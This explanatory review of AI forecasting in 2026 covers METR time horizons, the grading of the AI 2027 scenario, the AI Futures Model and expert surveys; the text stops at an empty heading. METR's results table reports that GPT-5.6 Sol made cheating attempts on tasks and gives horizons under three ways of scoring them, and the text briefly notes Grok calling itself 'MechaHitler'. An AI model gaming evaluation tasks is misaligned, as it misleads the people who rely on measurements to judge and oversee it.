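# AI forecasting in 2026: how earlier predictions scored and how timeline models changed

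## Measures and expectations at the start of 2026

AI forecasting means assigning dates and probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as a model's score on a test, AI companies' revenue, or the point when AI systems can do AI research without human help. Some forecasters extrapolate trends in computing power or test results. Others build simulations, survey experts, or pool predictions on sites such as Metaculus and Manifold. The field is small. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplies the trend line that several timeline models start from. The research group Epoch AI collects data on training runs, test scores and revenue, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs large surveys of experts. The AI Futures Project builds timeline models and wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast progress.

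A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date of some event. Most people quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, which hides how widely the probability is spread. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after his 10% date, and his 90% date is more than fifty years after his median. With a tail that long, the most likely single year is almost certainly earlier than the median, and even that year probably has only about a tenth of the total probability.

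A scenario describes one path through the future in enough detail that people can check it later. Its dates may differ from its authors' median forecasts. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Lifland's median for its main milestone, a superhuman coder, was 2030, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people mean different things by it, and uses narrower milestones instead.

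- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The formal test imagines the AI in a present-day company, running on 5% of the company's computing power. If the company could dismiss every human coder and still go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, the AI qualifies.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On top of coding, a SAR needs "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It has to match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best.
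- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model this means the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

"Takeoff" is the period from the automation of coding or AI research to superintelligence. A forecaster can expect an early AC and a slow takeoff, so readers can infer little about other milestones from the date of one unless the forecaster also gives the time between them.

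### How the time horizon works

To predict when AI will reach any of these milestones, forecasters need a measure they can extrapolate. Many use METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure.

They began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script, while an eight-hour one asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks, for 2,529 hours in all, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (For 21 tasks they had to rely on estimates.) Each AI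 model made about eight attempts per task, and the researchers marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each model:

*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length for humans, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* · e^(−1.39/β) if the logarithms are natural. With β around 0.86, that is about a fifth of *h*, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

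A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an AI works alone. The AI usually finishes such a task several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks near that length, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the code. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code.

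The estimates for single models are also rough. In January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote a note for METR (2026) about the measure's limits. Claude Opus 4.5, which then held the record, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author could not tell whether the "true" value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

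Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizon itself, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. But growth since 2024 looked faster, and by December 2025 Kokotajlo put the recent doubling time at about four months.

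If the time horizon is five hours on January 1, 2026, a seven-month doubling time would multiply it by 3.3 over the year, to about 16 hours, or two working days. A four-month doubling time would multiply it by eight, to 40 hours, or a full working week. The horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) around the end of 2028 on the slower trend and in autumn 2027 on the faster one.

Kokotajlo leaned toward expecting a return to the slower trend. He thought companies had sped up progress from 2024 by scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and that they could not keep scaling it as fast once it used most of their training compute.

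### Other yardsticks

The time horizon covers mostly software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is intended to measure general capability with a single score, using a method borrowed from educational testing. Epoch AI uses the results of many models on many benchmarks (standard tests) to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the statistics and lists detecting sudden accelerations as one of their uses. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, which also covers unreleased models.

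Effective compute measures the inputs to a model by multiplying training compute by the gains from better algorithms. If compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Timeline models often tie milestones to effective compute instead of to dates, because a slowdown in chip supply should delay the milestones.

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it, so an uplift of 1 means no gain. Some forecasts, such as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimate how quickly the gain above 1 doubles and extend that trend to the level of an AC. Kokotajlo already thought in December that uplift would be a better trend to extrapolate than the time horizon, "if only we had the data". The available data came largely from engineers' own impressions, and METR had found that people systematically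 overestimate their uplift.

The usual measure for grading a scenario after the fact is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A value of 1 means that progress was on schedule.

### Four paths to 2030

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published on February 3, was the broadest official statement of expectations. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, and used four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the years to 2030.

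If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do many tasks that take a person hours, but they still make things up and need people to prompt and check them. Progress could stall because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, because compute or investment runs short, or because nobody finds the next big algorithmic idea. Passenger aircraft speeds followed a similar pattern, rising until about 1960 and then levelling off. If progress merely slows, AI systems become useful assistants that cannot robustly learn new skills. In this scenario, the reasoning methods of recent years generalize less well than developers hoped, and investors see lower returns and invest less.

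If progress continues at its recent pace, AI systems resemble expert collaborators and finish many digital tasks that take a professional a month. This requires compute and data to keep growing, and developers to overcome weaknesses such as the inability to learn on the job. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work. The acceleration comes from algorithmic breakthroughs and AI's own contributions to AI development, on top of continued scaling.

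Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. Their trend figures fit the third, continued progress, fairly well. They put the 80% time horizon at about half an hour, doubling every seven months. Counting from the end of 2025, the horizon would reach about 190 hours by the end of 2030, a little over a working month. If it doubled every four months, it would pass a working month in autumn 2028, so on this measure the faster trend fits the acceleration scenario.

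The report's compute projections rest largely on Epoch AI's work. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues judge that this growth could continue until 2030 without hitting hard limits in chips or energy. They give the total growth by 2030 as 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. Both figures appear to use the same rate over different periods, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold growth in three years and 3,125-fold in five. Algorithmic efficiency also improves two- to sixfold a year, a range wide enough to outweigh many smaller disagreements about timelines.

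Funding is less certain than the supply of chips or power. Frontier training runs cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue falls short of expectations, companies may cut spending, which would substantially slow the fivefold growth.

The case for acceleration depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the evidence for that was mixed. AI agents beat humans at two-hour research engineering tasks but lost to them at eight-hour ones. In one trial, experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with excellent track records) gave it 8%. The estimate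 rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

The report takes more specific forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The experts saw an even chance of AI scoring 55% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. That forecast looks cautious, since the best score rose from 2% to about 41% during 2025. In the panel's median scenario, AI uses 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

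### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

In January, forecasters' skill could be checked unusually directly because around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 participants. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines better and cheaper than human workers at every task, by 2030.

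| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
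| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecaster was close on most benchmarks and too high on only one of the five. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that about two thirds of participants answered after the announcement. A rise to 40% on FrontierMath is much easier to predict from 24% than from 2%.

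Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also underestimated revenue, as did the group as a whole. The group did not overestimate benchmarks, though forecasters are commonly said to have made both errors.

Almost every forecaster got revenue wrong, and the median forecast was about half the real figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024 instead of year-end. But even with the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion, which was still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which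 it did.

In the AI Futures Project's results, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it sooner, so a year of benchmark results could not distinguish between the two views. This undercuts the inference that the world was on track for 2030, which the project noted would "naively" follow from accurate benchmark forecasts by a group with a 2030 median.

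### Expectations for growth and for AGI

The most aggressive extrapolation was based on revenue. Epoch AI's data in late 2025 showed frontier AI companies' revenue at roughly $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if this trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It called this extrapolation a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually plateaued, but gave the method some weight.

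For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, according to the summary that beSpacific (2026) reposted. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5%, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%.

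Forecasts of AGI spread over decades:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | October 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | December 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, median settings | December 2025 | AGI | 2034 |
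| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047 |

Wording explains much of the spread. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound nearly the same. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

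The same panel had taken a more modest view of AI's importance in summer 2025, when superforecasters were asked to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. They most often chose "technology of the decade", the same level as credit cards. But in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment (2026), a forecasting company, objected that there was "a very different story" in the institute's full report than in the published summary.

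A new AI Digest survey, which added a question on uplift, closed on January 25. Cotra's predictions for the end of 2026 were among the most specific made in January. She expected the longest reported 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might have been faster. She expected the ECI to rise from 154 to 169. By Epoch AI's rough rule of five points per doubling, that gain implies three doublings of the time horizon, to about 38 hours, so her two forecasts are not fully consistent, though the rule may be too rough for this comparison.

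She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion in annualized revenue, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave 5% to TED-AI, which she defined more strictly than the AI Futures Project did, as a single system better at physics than Einstein and at statecraft than Kissinger. Her time-horizon forecast was hard to check because METR needed new, longer tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. In May, METR warned that its existing suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

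## How AI 2027 and two older forecasts scored, February to August

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. The numbers in its footnotes and supplements make up much of what forecasters checked in 2026.

### The scenario

AI 2027 describes a 2025 in which AI agents attract attention but few regular users. The agents bungle simple errands, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, yet coding agents start to change how programmers work. By early 2026, algorithms at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistants. In mid-2026, China's leader begins to nationalize the country's AI research and orders a huge data center at the world's largest nuclear power plant. By the end of 2026, the job market for junior software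 engineers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30%, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027, and China steals it in February. Agent-3, a superhuman coder, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because other steps in research become bottlenecks. In September, Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, and the speedup rises to about 50 times. Superintelligence follows by early 2028. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down.

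The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the final text, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that they kept the story in 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with roughly a one-in-five chance of even faster progress. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website to correct misunderstandings about this.

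### Turning predictions into a speed

In February the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's claims about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, and the project recorded that valuation for OpenAI in October. Counting from the start of April to the end of each month, the rise took three months in the scenario and seven in reality, so the multiplier is 3/7, or 0.43. The project's own figure was 0.44.

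The overall score depends on how the multipliers are averaged. A plain average over all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly growing on schedule. The project argued that compute shouldn't count for nearly half the grade, because most of the uncertainty about timelines lies in what a given amount of compute can achieve. It therefore grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%, and chose "roughly 65%" as its headline figure.

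Dividing the time that passes in the scenario by the multiplier converts a pace into a date. January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after April 2025, and 33/0.65 is about 51 months, which gives mid-2029. So a takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, and its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 after adjusting for that.

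### The February grades

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | pace of 1 | 0.17 |

AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high. The best score was already 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by only 2.5 of the 13 predicted points. A more generous check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in late September, and called the forecast "remarkably close". The two checks probably differ because AI companies often report a second, higher score, achieved by using more computation on each problem.

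Kokotajlo and colleagues also set benchmark targets for early 2026, and these look more accurate. They expected 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench. The year-end results in the AI Digest survey were slightly below all three, with some time left before the targets were due.

The time horizon has two grades because the authors had published a graph with a mistake in it. Their April 2025 timelines model could produce many possible paths, and a central path among those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 rose more slowly at first than the curve on the graph. The 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of that central path, which is the right comparison for testing the model. It was moving at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which is the right comparison for testing what readers were told to expect. The authors thought their newer model would have given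 a grade between the two.

This disagreement grows over time. The 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026 on the old model's central path. It reaches about a year on a hand-built path in the newer model that is also meant to match AI 2027's speed. The same scenario therefore implies horizons that differ by a factor of about 17, so "on pace" means little unless the grader says which curve they used.

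The largest training run was the doubtful item on compute. The project was very unsure, but its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

Most of the descriptive claims held up. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, the agents struggled to find users, and coding agents took off, with Claude Code earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The race was closer than in the scenario, where OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. The project put the real gap among top American companies at zero to two months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected no more incidents as extreme as Bing's hostile chatbot of 2023, but xAI's Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". Their prediction excluded behavior that users deliberately provoked, and it's unclear how much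 of Grok's behavior was provoked.

The 65% grade means that progress in 2025 was much slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, but Kokotajlo and Lifland had both expected the scenario to be too fast. If the superhuman coder arrives in mid-2028, in line with Kokotajlo's median at publication, the average pace from April 2025 would be about 0.6 times the scenario's. Lifland's median of 2030 implies a pace of less than 0.4. Assuming any delay is spread evenly over the period, progress in 2025 was therefore slightly faster than Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than Lifland's.

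### The August regrade

By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics are used and how they are averaged. Kokotajlo used 75% as his main figure. At that pace an AC would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%.

Part of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from changes in method. The project dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. It also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and left out the largest Chinese company's compute budget for lack of data. It estimated uplift separately for public models and for the models companies use internally, whereas in February it had compared a single number with both predictions. These changes may not all push the score in the same direction, but they mean that the rise doesn't cleanly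 measure faster progress.

The biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, because the survey the project had picked showed no increase. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader argued that the survey was more trustworthy than the authors' feeling that AI had become a much bigger topic, since the people they notice mostly care about AI already. One author agreed that other people should trust the survey more if they knew nothing else, but he added that the category perhaps should not have been graded at all, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That argument is sound, but the project should have made it before the category scored badly.

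The clearest miss in the story was the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for compute. The AI Futures Project had seen no sign of either, though its team said they weren't China experts. The related figures were more accurate. The estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI compute still seemed reasonable. The scenario put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain, and the ECI showed a gap of about seven months (an earlier version of the post had said four). The scenario also has OpenBrain able to withstand criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but the project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI could not.

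The forecasters' own timelines moved in the same direction as the grades. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved its medians to earlier dates. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

### How far to trust the grades

The AI Futures Project picked the metrics, set the weights and graded its own predictions. But it published every numerical grade in a spreadsheet, and averaging by category lowered its score. It probably graded the descriptive claims more leniently. For example, it counted AI 2027's warning about bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk ratings. A reader objected that both companies had acted as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger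 safeguards.

One critic argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, because the whole takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centers. On this view, the 0.17 for uplift is much more concerning than the average.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low figure came mainly from a revised baseline. They wrote AI 2027 before METR published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping. By their later estimates, uplift started lower than they had thought but rose at roughly the expected rate, so that by the end of 2025 it was about where they had originally placed it in early 2025. If they are right, a pace multiplier is the wrong way to describe the error. Being eight or nine months behind the forecast would push every later date back by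 eight or nine months, while a pace of 0.17 would multiply every waiting time by about six. Nobody had good measurements of uplift at either date, however, so their reply depends on their own revised guess.

They also noted that revenue had moved above the scenario's path by spring and that valuation had roughly caught up with it. A private company's valuation changes mostly when it raises money or sells shares, so this metric can go from a pace of 0.44 to about 1 within months, and a single reading is of little use to a forecaster.

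The method also has a more basic limit, because using a pace multiplier assumes that the world is following the scenario's path at some other speed. Up to the end of 2026 the scenario mostly extends existing trends, while 2027 depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Someone who expects the loop to stall could therefore have made much the same predictions for 2025. The critic went further and said that people on either side would make nearly the same predictions until very strong AI arrives. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence before then, if people looked for it and interpreted it carefully. Even so, the authors had written in February that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

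An outside tracker sorts 53 predictions from AI 2027 by status. In spring 2026 its maker rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. That puts 27 of the 53, or 51%, on schedule or better. The share is 61% without the untestable predictions, and 87% without the emerging ones as well. These figures can't be compared directly with the project's 65%, which measures speed. The two assessments also aren't fully independent, because the tracker's maker uses the project's grades as one of his reference points.

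In the tracker, capability and compute milestones tended to arrive later than AI 2027 predicted, while security milestones arrived earlier, a difference that doesn't show up in an average. For example, Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. In the scenario, that level of hacking skill arrives with Agent-2 in early 2027.

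AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, which was unusual among forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts by less. AI company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

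### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, written in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it, and he challenged critics to show a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

He predicted the general direction of AI very well. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the essay with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out intermediate steps), gains from giving models more computation when they answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. His entry for 2023 describes intense hype around chatbots that people enjoy but seldom use for important work, which is close to what happened in the year after ChatGPT's release.

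In this earlier forecast, Kokotajlo's specific dates were often too late. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would match strong human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. By the pace-multiplier method, progress toward both was more than twice as fast as he predicted. Grades of single events are noisy, but AI 2027 erred in the opposite direction, so he doesn't simply tend to predict things too early.

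Kokotajlo's main error was expecting AI-written propaganda to become a powerful force in politics. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that this had not happened by April 2025. Kokotajlo, who later reviewed the essay for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, has accepted that propaganda was less effective than he feared.

For 2026, the essay predicted that AI assistants would finally do serious economic work by combining language models with methods from game-playing AI. That is a fair description of coding agents, which companies train by reinforcement learning on top of a language model. The essay gave more space to AI companions that chat with users while playing video games with them, and these have mattered much less. Overall, it predicted the technology well and AI's effect on politics poorly.

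### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued mostly from trends, and projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year.

Nathan Delisle audited these trends in June 2025 and found them roughly supported, though individual models differed from the trend by up to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three). The *International AI Safety Report*'s estimates are, if anything, higher. The AI Futures Project guessed that no company had clearly exceeded GPT-4.5's training compute by the end of 2025. That guess fits the trends less well, but it concerns a few secret training runs over less than a year.

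A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on track were the compute trends, investment in data centers (which had run ahead of his projections) and his claim that AI models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The evidence for that claim was that models scored about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering. Both tests consist of well-specified tasks, unlike much graduate work, so "on track" seems a little generous. Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about revenue: he had sketched about $100 billion a year, but in March 2026 Jamie Harris's evaluation put the most generous estimate of the real figure at about $60 billion.

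The most important prediction, that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, was still open. Coding agents were strong, but in mid-2026 the scorecard's maker saw no demonstration of AI carrying out research from start to finish. Aschenbrenner also expected a formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that prediction was still open too.

His clear error was expecting open models, which anyone can download, to fade as leading American companies kept their algorithms secret. In mid-2026, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best closed models and much cheaper. DeepSeek had also made real advances in model design, although American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs.

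Some readers of the scorecard thought "wrong" was too harsh, because the best models are still closed and investors are betting heavily that they'll stay ahead. But Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on a broader claim. He wanted companies to guard algorithms and model weights as national secrets so that the United States could turn its lead into a lasting advantage. If rivals can download something nearly as good within half a year, secrecy extends that lead by only months. Those months could still be decisive if AI research speeds up as sharply as he expected.

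## Time horizons and the timeline models built on them, January to August

The AI Futures Project took its main forecasts from a simulation, the AI Futures Model, rather than from AI 2027's pace. It released the model at the end of December 2025 and revised it in April and August 2026.

### The AI Futures Model

The model follows one leading AI company through three stages. The first, automating coding, starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess about which horizon corresponds to an AC. The model ties the horizon to effective compute instead of dates, and AI's help with research makes the AC arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project also expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially ("superexponentially"), because an AI able to outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

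The second stage, automating research taste, runs from the AC to the SAR. Automated coding lets the company set up experiments faster, but the company still has limited compute to run them. The length of this stage depends on how tight that limit is, how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly it improves.

In the third stage, takeoff, AI does the research without people. A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the last, even though new ideas keep getting harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings, better research taste alone isn't enough, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings speed up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind AI 2027. More compute also speeds up takeoff in every case.

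The new model put full coding automation much later than the April 2025 model did. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the AC, in January 2027 if the horizon grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model predicted December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later.

About two of the five years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before it can automate coding completely. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had inflated its estimate of how much intermediate AIs would help. Three other changes added about a year each: new estimates of how the horizon grows, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and accounting for the compute that experiments need. Only about 0.6 years of the total came from new data, which showed 80% horizons rising more slowly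 than expected. The delay came mostly from correcting modeling mistakes, so it is weak evidence that AI progress itself had slowed.

### METR's 2026 measurements

On January 29 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger version of its task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

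METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The doubling time since 2023 was now 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, compared with 165 days on the old task suite. The change came from revised estimates for existing models, not from new models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

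The main results on this suite were:

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | January (re-estimate) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January (re-estimate) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February, corrected in March | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |
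| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | June | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June | over 270 h | none given |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In early March Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since the benchmark was nearly saturated.

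### Why the measure ran out

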